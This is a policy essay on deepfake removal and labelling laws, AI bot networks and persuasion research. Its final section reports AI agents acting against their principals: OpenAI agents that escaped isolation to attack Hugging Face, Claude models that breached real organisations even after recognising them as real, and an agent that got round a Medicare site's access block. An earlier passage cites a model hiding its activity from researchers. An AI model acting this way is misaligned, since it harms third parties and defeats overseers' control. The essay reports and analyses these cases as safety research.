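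Removal also works less well when a fake is easy to remake. Platforms can recognise a picture they have already removed by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A simple hash changes completely if someone crops the picture, though better ones tolerate small edits. Neither kind will match a new fake of the same woman in a different pose, so she has to find and report that one too. The FTC has asked platforms to consider using hashes, but the Act requires only "reasonable efforts" to find identical copies, and Orrick notes that nobody knows what that means.

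### Wrongful takedowns

A platform has far more to lose by keeping a picture up than by taking it down. If the FTC penalised every missed deadline at the maximum rate, ignoring a request that the platform thinks has a 1 per cent chance of being valid would cost it about $530 on average. Removing the picture costs it almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. The Act also doesn't give the person who posted the picture a right to contest the removal.

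A malicious stranger could therefore get an adult performer's own videos taken down, and a news site could lose a photograph that embarrasses someone powerful. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. The law doesn't cover a fake that mocks a president without nudity or sexual content, but a platform with two days to respond and a long queue of requests may remove it without looking closely.

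Nobody knows how often wrongful takedowns happen, because the platforms haven't published figures. The risk is serious enough to justify amending the law. Without weakening the 48-hour rule, Congress could give the person who posted the image a quick appeal and penalise people who knowingly file false requests.

### How marking works

Labelling laws leave the fake online and tell people what it is. They rely on provenance marking, which can take several forms.

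Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture. Metadata that follows C2PA, an industry standard, can record which tool made an image and how it was later edited, with a cryptographic signature that reveals tampering. But a screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and platforms often remove it from uploaded files.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it might be a pattern of tiny colour changes that software can detect but people can't see. It can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may destroy it.

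Text can carry a watermark too. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) explains that the developer makes its model slightly more likely to choose certain words, and anyone with the key can look for the bias. The method works on essays but fails on short posts. Suppose the key marks half of all possible words as favoured, and the model picks a favoured word 60 per cent of the time. A 20-word sentence would have about 12 favoured words, which ordinary writing would reach by chance about a quarter of the time. A 1,000-word essay would have about 600, which would happen by chance in less than one in a billion ordinary essays.

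Neither metadata nor a watermark tells a viewer anything until some software reads it and displays a visible label.

### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, although some had until December to start. People and organisations that use AI professionally have to disclose deepfakes to their audience. The Act defines deepfakes more broadly than usual, to include realistic fakes of places and events as well as people.

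More than 190 organisations, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code on how to comply with the law, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter on misinformation. The code asks providers for both signed metadata and a watermark, so that one may survive if the other is lost. The European Commission published its guidelines on interpreting the law on 20 July (DLA Piper, 2026), which left companies only 13 days to absorb them before the duties began.

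The disclosure duty on users does little to restrain most of the people who cause the worst harm. It doesn't apply to someone who makes a fake for personal reasons, such as a man who turns a colleague's photograph into a fake nude. A swindler who uses a deepfake to impersonate a finance director on a video call is covered, but he is very unlikely to label it. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) concludes that the duty binds those who already intend to comply.

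The duty on providers is better designed, because they must add the mark whether or not the user wants it. A criminal using a commercial video generator would leave a trace that a bank or a meeting app could look for. He can avoid leaving one by running an open model on his own computer and removing the part that adds the mark. Santos and Castellanos (2026), in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, complain that the code relies on voluntary cooperation for open models, and that nobody can enforce compliance once the weights are public.

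Viewers may also not know that a fake has been marked. The EU's rules only encourage social networks to preserve hidden marks and help users detect them. Advertisers must label fakes visibly even if they carry a hidden mark, but private users don't have to, so many marked fakes can reach people without a visible label.

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of image, video and audio generators to embed hidden marks and offer a free tool that detects them. A 2025 amendment will require large platforms, from January 2027, to show users any provenance information that a file carries. If the platforms comply, this will address a gap that the EU left.

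### Do platforms show the labels?

Tests from before these laws applied suggest that companies don't do enough voluntarily. In 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded 516 AI-made posts to several large platforms, which labelled only about 30 per cent of them. That year the Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, with its provenance metadata intact. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, in a notice in its description.

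Partial labelling isn't very informative. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 videos are AI-made and a platform labels 30 of them. Of the 970 videos without a label, 70 are AI-made, so a viewer who sees no label can be about 93 per cent sure that a video wasn't made with AI, compared with 90 per cent without any labelling. The 70 are also likely to include the worst fakes, because their makers have the most reason to remove the marks that identify AI video.

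Labels on some content may make viewers see unlabelled content as more truthful, which European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* describes as an "implied authenticity effect". This would help people who deceive with genuine footage, since it would carry no AI label. For example, posts about recent school protests in France used real but unrelated riot scenes to blame particular ethnic groups.

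The same article cites a study of platforms' own reports under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to these reports, platforms removed synthetic media or showed it to fewer people more often than they labelled it.

### Does a warning work when people see it?

Experiments have had mixed results. RMIT cites research in which added information made people less susceptible to the claims in deepfake videos, and other research in which labels barely changed how persuasive an article was. European Law Blog cites studies in which AI labels made people less likely to believe accurate claims. A label can therefore reduce readers' trust in an honest publisher without showing them whether the story is true.

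Evidence also suggests that a deepfake keeps some of its influence after people learn it is fake. In experiments published in 2026, the psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other misconduct. Many participants who had been warned that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning, still relied on the confession when they judged the person.

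This weakens the case for labeling damaging fakes, since a viewer can accept that a confession never happened and still think less of the person. But labels may still be useful. The participants knew little else about the stranger they were judging, whereas voters usually know more about a candidate. Warnings might also work better against fraud than against reputational harm, because an employee who learns that his finance director's face is fake has an obvious reason not to send the money.

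### Masnick's objection

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the EU aimed its labelling duty at a threat that never really materialised. He says people have correctly identified most altered content as fake, and the more common problem is the liar's dividend, where people dismiss genuine material as fake. Meanwhile, the duty burdens honest users. He worries that readers hostile to AI will use watermarks to accuse writers of cheating, even those who used a chatbot only to check a draft. A watermark doesn't show whether a machine composed an essay or only tidied up a paragraph.

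His main example is Anthropic, which began watermarking its chatbot's text worldwide. He concedes that this goes further than the EU requires. The law exempts AI that assists with standard editing, and under the code, text that a model only translated or spellchecked doesn't need a mark. Some of the burden he describes therefore comes from how Anthropic chose to comply, although he also accepts that separating generated text from edited text would be difficult.

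The Grok images show that the threat did materialise, so Masnick is wrong to say that deepfakes aren't much of a problem. But the images support the case for deepfake laws in general much better than the case for labels. A woman whose colleagues have seen a faked nude picture of her gains very little from a caption saying "made with AI", and Santos and Castellanos, who work with victims and journalists on suspected deepfakes, warn against mistaking a label for protection. Masnick is largely right that labels suit the problem people expected, mass political deception, better than the one they got.

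Supporters could still defend the duty on providers as a cheap way to help platforms and investigators. If most commercial tools mark their images, platforms can filter those images and investigators can trace them to a tool, however viewers interpret the labels. That supports keeping marks on images, audio and video, but it is a weaker reason to mark text, where the people most likely to be harmed are students and writers falsely accused of using AI.

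### Banning the tool

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has also prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers AI-made child sexual abuse material too. Lawmakers explain its scope in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

- It markets a system intended to make such material.
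- It markets a general system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material, without reasonable safeguards to prevent it.

The first covers a nudify app. The second could cover an image generator such as Grok if ordinary users could easily get round its filters. Users break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden material, not if they get a nude image by accident. Companies may still develop models capable of producing such material.

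The EU's rule is more careful than Minnesota's ban on nudify apps, which can punish even an unwitting company. In the EU, a company with good safeguards has a defence, and it has to correct failures when people report them. In a July post on Techdirt, Masnick called nudify apps bad but described the Minnesota law as "ridiculously overbroad".

Like the Take It Down Act, the EU ban excludes realistic pictures in which intimate parts stay covered. The ban may therefore still allow a generator that puts real women in bikinis without their consent, though privacy law might apply. The ban is only days old, so there is no evidence yet about compliance.

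It does give regulators useful practice, because they will have to judge whether a developer's filters and refusal training match the state of the art and whether people can get round them. A regulator checking whether a model would help someone make a weapon would need much the same skills. The Take It Down Act mostly requires its enforcer to check whether a platform met a deadline, which is little preparation for testing models.

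Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Danish government introduced the bill in October 2026, following a political agreement of June 2025. Unlike the EU ban, the bill also covers material that isn't intimate. It allows satire, parody and social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, a limit that someone will have to interpret.

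The NO FAKES Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in the US Congress in April 2025, would give people a federal right over AI-made replicas of their voice and likeness. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Election deepfakes and the First Amendment

By June 2026, 31 American states had laws on deepfakes in elections, of which 28 required a disclosure and three prohibited certain deepfakes. There is little sign that these laws kept deepfakes out of the midterms. Since 2019, Texas has banned deceptive videos in the 30 days before an election, but the ban doesn't cover videos released earlier. Campaigners made several fakes of James Talarico during the Senate race. Some American laws on election deepfakes have also failed in court.

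The California case *Kohls v. Bonta* shows why. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it, and Governor Newsom said that such a video should be illegal. In September Newsom signed two laws. One let people sue anyone who maliciously distributed materially deceptive content about a candidate close to an election. The other made large platforms block or label such content. Kohls sued the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and was later joined by other plaintiffs, including X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

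Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law in October 2024. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The First Amendment protects a good deal of false speech, including false speech about politicians.
2. California's law singled out speech because of what it said, so the state had to show that it served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.
3. Protecting elections is a serious interest, but the law reached any deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's prospects, which is much broader than defamation or fraud.
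4. The state had milder options. It could rely on existing laws, and candidates could answer a fake with speech of their own.

The law allowed labeled parody, but the label had to be as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's video, the label would have filled the screen. Mendez thought this would obscure the joke, so he ruled against the law despite the exception.

In August 2025 the judge struck down both laws, the first because it violated the First Amendment and the second because it conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Because of that conflict, he didn't need to decide whether the second law also violated the First Amendment.

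The ruling on platforms doesn't threaten the Take It Down Act, because Congress, unlike a state, can make exceptions to federal statutes. The free-speech ruling could matter more, especially if someone challenges the Act over wrongful removals. But the case for restricting sexual images is much stronger than for political fakes. A candidate can often answer a fake speech with a real one, but telling people that a nude picture is fake doesn't restore a woman's privacy. The supreme courts of Illinois, Vermont and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent.

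Mendez's third point also suggests how California could try again. In 2018 the US Supreme Court indicated that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. A law confined to such messages would cover the fake Biden call that told people in New Hampshire not to vote, without affecting Kohls. But that call, the clearest case of a harmful election deepfake, hardly required a new law, because the Federal Communications Commission had already fined the consultant behind it $6 million under older rules against disguising a caller's identity.

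### What acting early achieved

The EU's duty to label deepfakes is the best example of a government trying to act before harm occurred. The Commission included it in its proposal of April 2021, when convincing fakes still took some skill to make. The Commission correctly foresaw how the technology would develop, but it focused on deception, and the duty did not apply until more than five years later. By then, the best-documented harm was sexual abuse, which a label does little to prevent.

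The correction was much faster. The ban on intimate imagery wasn't in the Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the member states' governments added it in March 2026, while the European Parliament proposed its own. The final ban applied nine months later. The EU could move this quickly partly because the AI Act already had a list of prohibited practices that lawmakers could add to. This supports Tokson and colleagues' claim that an early law makes later ones easier, at least when they concern the same companies.

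The removal requirement achieved its aim most directly, because it gave victims something they wanted and bound companies that could provide it. But it came late, years after people began posting sexual deepfakes in 2017. If Congress had passed the same rule in 2018, few of its technical details would be out of date now. A duty to take down an intimate image within 48 hours works the same way whether someone made the image with an old face-swapping program or with Grok.

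## Bot networks: measured influence and the rules that reach them

A removal rule works for sexual deepfakes because the woman shown in one can report it. People who argue with a bot network rarely find out that they did, so hardly anyone complains, and legislators have to rely on researchers and companies to tell them how much harm these networks do. The harm depends on how much a network produces, how many real people see it, and whether it changes what they believe or do. There is plenty of evidence about production, but very little about persuasion in ordinary social media feeds.

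### What language models change

The operator of an older bot network wrote one message and had hundreds of accounts post it, perhaps with a few words swapped. Platforms looked for accounts that behaved too similarly to be independent, such as fifty that posted the same sentence within a minute.

The operator of a bot network can use a language model to give each account its own character, such as a retired nurse in Lyon who distrusts the mayor and can't spell. Software sends the model this description, a record of the account's earlier posts, and the posts it might answer. The model writes a reply and the software publishes it. The account can then answer questions, bring up last week's argument and post at odd hours. Five hundred such accounts could complain about the same hospital without sharing a sentence, so investigators can no longer find the network by searching for copied text.

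But a new account has no followers, however well the model writes its posts. The operator also still needs phone numbers, internet addresses and software to run the accounts, and these can reveal that the accounts are connected.

### The warning about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026, is the best-known warning about such networks. Its 22 authors include the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Maria Ressa. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

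They distinguish documented trends from projections, and call the harms to democracy "conditional claims". Their main claims divide roughly like this:

| Claim | Status when they wrote |
|---|---|
| Models can write falsehoods that readers rate as more human than those people write | Observed in experiments |
| Models can change firmly held beliefs | Observed in the laboratory |
| Networks flood the web with articles so that future AI models will repeat them | Partly observed: the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network seems built for this |
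| One operator runs thousands of personas that coordinate among themselves | Forecast |
| Swarms test millions of variations and spread the most effective | Forecast |
| A fake majority changes what real people believe | Forecast |
| Manufactured doubt about courts and election officials makes people accept a postponed election | Forecast |

Some evidence for parts of this has since appeared. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition group whose members shared an AI agent with long-term memory files. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. This matches the parts of the definition about memory and oversight, but it isn't evidence of thousands of agents adapting to one another, and the harms in the last two rows of the table are still forecasts.

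### What the networks produce

France's Viginum agency described Matryoshka, a pro-Russian network, in a 2024 report, before the network began targeting candidates in France's 2027 presidential election. Some of its accounts post fake reports in the style of real news outlets, and others send these to journalists and fact-checkers and ask them to investigate. This can publicize the fakes even when the journalists debunk them.

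In August 2026 Viginum attributed the fakes about Gabriel Attal to Matryoshka with high confidence, according to Topky's *Rusko malo opäť zasahovať do francúzskej politiky*. Antena 3's *Fostul premier al lui Macron, atacat de ruși înaintea alegerilor prezidențiale* reports that the agency used the term "pro-Russian", which is more cautious than saying the Russian state ordered the campaign. French security sources blamed the fakes about Raphaël Glucksmann and Édouard Philippe on a different network, Storm-1516, which French authorities link to Russian intelligence.

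The Matryoshka network is prolific but cruder than a swarm. According to The Kyiv Independent's *Fact check*, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, had counted 89 of Matryoshka's fake reports about French presidential candidates by mid-October. The Insider reports that all eight videos about Attal ended with the same conclusion, that the scandal would weaken him before the election.

Commercial operators produce even more. Anthropic traced about 70 invented news sites to a French advertising agency that had used its Claude model to write for them. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of made-up journalists, and more than 250 fake accounts commented on them. The agency rewrote the same stories to suit opposite political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little visible engagement. The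 sites also made the mistake of publishing almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025.

An Istanbul technology firm sold access to an election-manipulation platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform had about a thousand fake accounts on X and data on voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies. Anthropic found no evidence that the platform's material had spread into real communities.

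These low figures may partly reflect how Anthropic finds its cases. It can see an operation while someone is still building it, and it bans the accounts, sometimes before they have an audience. It can't see operators who run open models on their own computers, so its report could be missing the most successful networks. Matryoshka is a useful check because nobody stopped it early and it still attracted very few viewers.

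### Who sees it

An unnamed French security source said the Attal campaign drew only a few thousand views. If 3,000 different voters saw one of the fakes and a tenth of them turned against Attal, he would lose 300 votes. In the first round of the 2022 election, about 420,000 votes separated the second-placed candidate, who reached the run-off, from the third. The direct effect would have to be more than a thousand times larger to close a gap like that, although news coverage of the fakes could reach many more people.

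Even a high view count may be weak evidence of influence. The platform aimed at Malaysia let its users set how many artificial views a politician should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The firm's own dashboard showed millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic couldn't verify them, and many may have come from bots.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes something close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on six different X accounts. The most popular, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, had more than 150,000 views. The least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, had 57. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship.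 Six tweets are a tiny sample, but the result fits the other cases. In Anthropic's report, state media backed the operations with the widest real audiences, including one that broadcast through an FM radio station in the Central African Republic.

The best study of exposure covers a campaign that predates modern language models. During the 2016 American election, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 American Twitter users and worked out which Russian posts had probably appeared in their feeds. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of the exposure. Schroeder and colleagues report that the study detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

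This is good evidence against a large effect on the electorate as a whole, but much weaker evidence about the people who saw the most Russian posts, because that group, 1 per cent of 1,500, is only 15 people. Schroeder and colleagues add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human staff limited how quickly it could work. AI removes much of that limit, but finding an audience is still difficult.

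### How persuasive AI is in conversation

AI can change people's minds in experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the average condition, the model moved them 9.4 points towards its side compared with a control group. Participants who talked to GPT-4o retained between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial change a month later.

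Personalised arguments, which many people worry bots will use on voters, were less than half a point more persuasive on average in these experiments. Giving people more facts and evidence worked better, although the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims.

The UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford followed this with a comparison of AI and skilled humans, first released in June 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

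| Human opponents | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p.

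Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, or any effect on a new donation. A conversation the night before an election could therefore matter much more than one the previous summer.

The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. A bot posing as a retired nurse would face much the same limit, because people would suspect a machine if they got 300 words back in under a second. Its operator would lose the superhuman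 advantage but still have the equivalent of a thousand skilled debaters.

### Why a feed is different

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, were paid, and spent a median of 14 minutes on each political conversation. Someone scrolling through a feed may give a post only two seconds, and a post that would persuade an attentive reader has no effect on someone who doesn't read it.

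In the 2025 experiments, participants who read a 200-word message from a model, without any conversation, also changed their views, by about 7 points. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive. Attention is probably a larger difference between an experiment and a social media feed than conversation is, since these participants had a reason to read all 200 words.

A feed also contains posts from other people, and a user who sees a bot attack a hospital may see a friend defend it a minute later. Users also choose whom to follow, so a partisan bot may mostly reach people who already agree with it. According to both the 2025 and 2026 papers, people are unlikely to hold such long conversations outside a paid study.

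These experiments could also underestimate a bot network's influence. Each participant talked to one partner, whereas a bot network would try to make an opinion look popular by expressing it through hundreds of accounts that appear independent. People often take their cue from what others seem to think, and neither set of experiments tested that effect. Repeated contact over months might also increase that influence, or people might learn to ignore it.

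The experiments apply most directly to private messages. In the operation aligned with the Iranian opposition group, Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copied his style and held live political conversations with his contacts from his cloned account. Those people had a reason to trust him and to answer at length. These conversations resemble the experiments much more closely than mass posting on X does, though Anthropic doesn't know whether they changed anyone's mind.

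### Rules that make bots identify themselves

California has had a bot disclosure law since July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead a person in the state about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An operator can comply by clearly stating that the account is a bot.

The law has large gaps. It defines a bot as an account whose posts are entirely or almost entirely automated, so it probably doesn't cover a worker who pastes ChatGPT's comments into fake profiles by hand. It also wouldn't cover an automated campaign against a vaccination programme if nobody was selling anything or trying to influence a vote. And it puts no duty on platforms. An early draft would have made them investigate accounts that users reported as bots, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that people would use the reports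 to silence or unmask real speakers.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that talk directly to people to design them so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious. This works well for a bank's chatbot, but when a bot network is built on an open model, the provider may be the person running the deception, who has a strong incentive to ignore the rule.

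Besides labels on deepfakes, the Act requires disclosure when someone publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest. This disclosure isn't required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A fake newspaper could name an editor who doesn't exist to claim this exception, and a regulator would then have to find out who ran the paper.

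Disclosure might not make a single bot much less persuasive, just as a label might not make an AI-written article much less persuasive. It would do more against a fake majority, because five hundred accounts labeled as bots would no longer look like five hundred angry patients.

But an operator abroad is very unlikely to admit it. To enforce the duty, a regulator has to identify him, bring him within reach of a court and threaten a penalty that outweighs what he gains from lying. Viginum could name the Matryoshka network, but a French court can't easily collect a fine from people in Russia. Small open models also let an operator avoid American AI companies. In the 2025 experiments, software that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

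National laws can reach some operators. The advertising agency behind the 70 news sites was in France, and the operators in Anthropic's Kenyan and Bangladeshi cases were targeting their own countries. A law against selling fake accounts and engagement could reach companies with offices, bank accounts and clients. The United States has banned the sale of fake followers and views for commercial purposes since October 2024, and legislators could extend a similar ban to political customers. Schroeder and colleagues recommend disrupting this market but warn that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information and may not want to restrict their own tools.

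### Duties on platforms

A platform can delete a fake account wherever its operator lives, which makes platform duties much more useful against foreign networks. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake accounts and automated use. They must also give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because users could buy its blue "verified" tick without meaningful identity checks and partly because X obstructed researchers' access to data.

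Schroeder and colleagues would go further, with continuous monitoring for signs that accounts are secretly acting together and public audits of how well the monitoring works. This monitoring wouldn't require anyone to decide which opinions are true. They doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money.

The main danger of such a duty is that platforms may mistake real people who coordinate for bots. If a nurses' union asks 2,000 members to post the same paragraph about hospital staffing, the members may look more suspicious than a bot swarm whose accounts all write differently. A government could also use the duty to press platforms into removing its critics. Any law should therefore give people a quick way to appeal and require platforms to publish how many of the accounts they removed belonged to real people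 acting independently.

### Identity checks and anonymity

Platforms could instead make every user prove they are human. This would raise the cost of running a thousand accounts, but millions of people have no official identification, and criminals can hijack or rent verified accounts. The requirement could also expose dissidents and whistleblowers who depend on anonymity.

From 2007, South Korea required users of large websites to verify their identities before posting. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users from one internet company. The following year, the country's constitutional court unanimously struck down the rule as an excessive restriction on free speech. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that Ohio could not ban anonymous campaign leaflets, so a US law requiring everyone to post under a real name would probably be struck down too.

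A less intrusive system would let users prove to a platform that they are unique humans without revealing who they are. A trusted body would check each user's passport once and issue a cryptographic token as proof. Schroeder and colleagues support this kind of verified but anonymous posting. The system's success would depend on whether people trusted the body that issued the tokens, and on whether poor users started selling theirs.

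They also suggest small subscription fees. At $1 a month, a thousand accounts would cost $12,000 a year. That might deter a student running a fake news page, but not a well-funded operation. While investigating the tweets, OpenAI found a proposal linked to Rybar with an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000 for its most ambitious project, and $12,000 is 2 per cent of that. Fees would also drive away some real users.

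### What would show an effect on votes

Governments may have to act against online manipulation before anyone has measured how much it persuades people. In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, partly because of manipulation on social media, without estimating how many votes the manipulation had changed.

Platforms could help researchers produce such an estimate. After identifying a bot network, a platform could hide its posts from a randomly chosen half of users while it finished investigating, then delete the accounts. The other half would see no more of the network than they would have without the experiment. Researchers could survey both groups about the candidates, and in the United States they could compare turnout using public voting records.

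The experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point change in turnout from a starting point of 50 per cent. A simple comparison between two groups of 750, about the size of the 2016 study, would reliably detect only changes of about 7 points or more.

A smaller experiment could test whether a fake majority changes people's views. Volunteers would use an artificial social network for several weeks. Some would see ten arguments against a policy from ten apparently separate people, and others would see the same ten arguments from one account. If the first group changed its views more, and still held the new views a few months later, the result would support the central forecast about swarms.

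Researchers would then need to show that a network outside the laboratory had reached enough undecided voters to matter, counting only views by real people. If several large experiments found no effect, legislators would have good reason to drop the general rules on bots and focus on private impersonation and the firms that sell fake accounts.

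## Whether model misbehaviour is evidence of extreme risk

People make deepfakes and run bot networks on purpose. In 2026 the public learned that AI systems had broken into real organisations' computers without anyone intending it. Some people see these break-ins as early signs of catastrophe, reasoning that if today's models act against instructions and do minor damage, more capable ones may also act against instructions and cause a disaster.

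An incident of model misbehaviour is direct evidence only that the tendency exists now. Inferring extreme risk from it also requires assuming that the tendency will persist as models improve, that the possible damage will grow with their abilities, and that safeguards will fall behind.

### The arguments before 2026

Tokson uses misbehaviour to estimate the chance that a very capable AI would pursue goals at odds with human interests, which is one step on the way to extinction. One of his examples is a system that learned to pretend it was inactive to avoid researchers' scrutiny. Tokson also points out that employees and companies often fail the people they are supposed to serve, so the problem isn't unique to software. Even on his account, though, misbehaviour provides little evidence about the other steps, such as whether AI could wipe people out.

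Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers already test for it and can examine a model's internals, which gives them an advantage over the model.

They also expect companies to demand proof that a system is reliable before giving it consequential work. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory.

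Narayanan and Kapoor worry about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to get the highest score. In a boat-racing game, an AI trained this way circled the same few targets to collect points and never finished the race. They predicted that in the real world such agents would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous", a prediction that the events of 2026 tested.

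### Three disclosures

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both independent research groups.

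The agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the following day.

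*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) called the attack a "warning shot". OpenAI had locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. It also began requiring automated monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models broke into three real organisations while they were supposed to be attacking fictional ones. At one organisation, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems and stole a security company's credentials. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity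 tests on the day it found the first signs of the break-ins. It later paused some training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

The third case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal test when a Medicare statistics website blocked its access to some information. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent got round the restriction and opened files that weren't public. The files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and the government believes they contained no personal information. Three other Australian agencies may also have been affected. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) says this could be the first known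 case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the developer told the victim | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Anthropic's three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Medicare website | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | Late September |

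Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, but the Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July did not. OpenAI told Australia 30 days after it found the problem, by writing to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. It said it had needed the time to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Most of these victims might never have known if developers hadn't checked their own records and disclosed what they found.

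### Why the models did it

People have explained the incidents in four ways: the tests were set up wrongly, the models were optimising for a score, the models had goals of their own, or the companies were negligent. More than one explanation can be true of the same incident.

Misconfigured tests explain most of what happened at Anthropic. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Claude had orders to break into a target and treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training.

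That explanation is incomplete. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and none stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. Only the newest model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. A correctly sealed test would have prevented the damage, but the models would still have had the same flaw.

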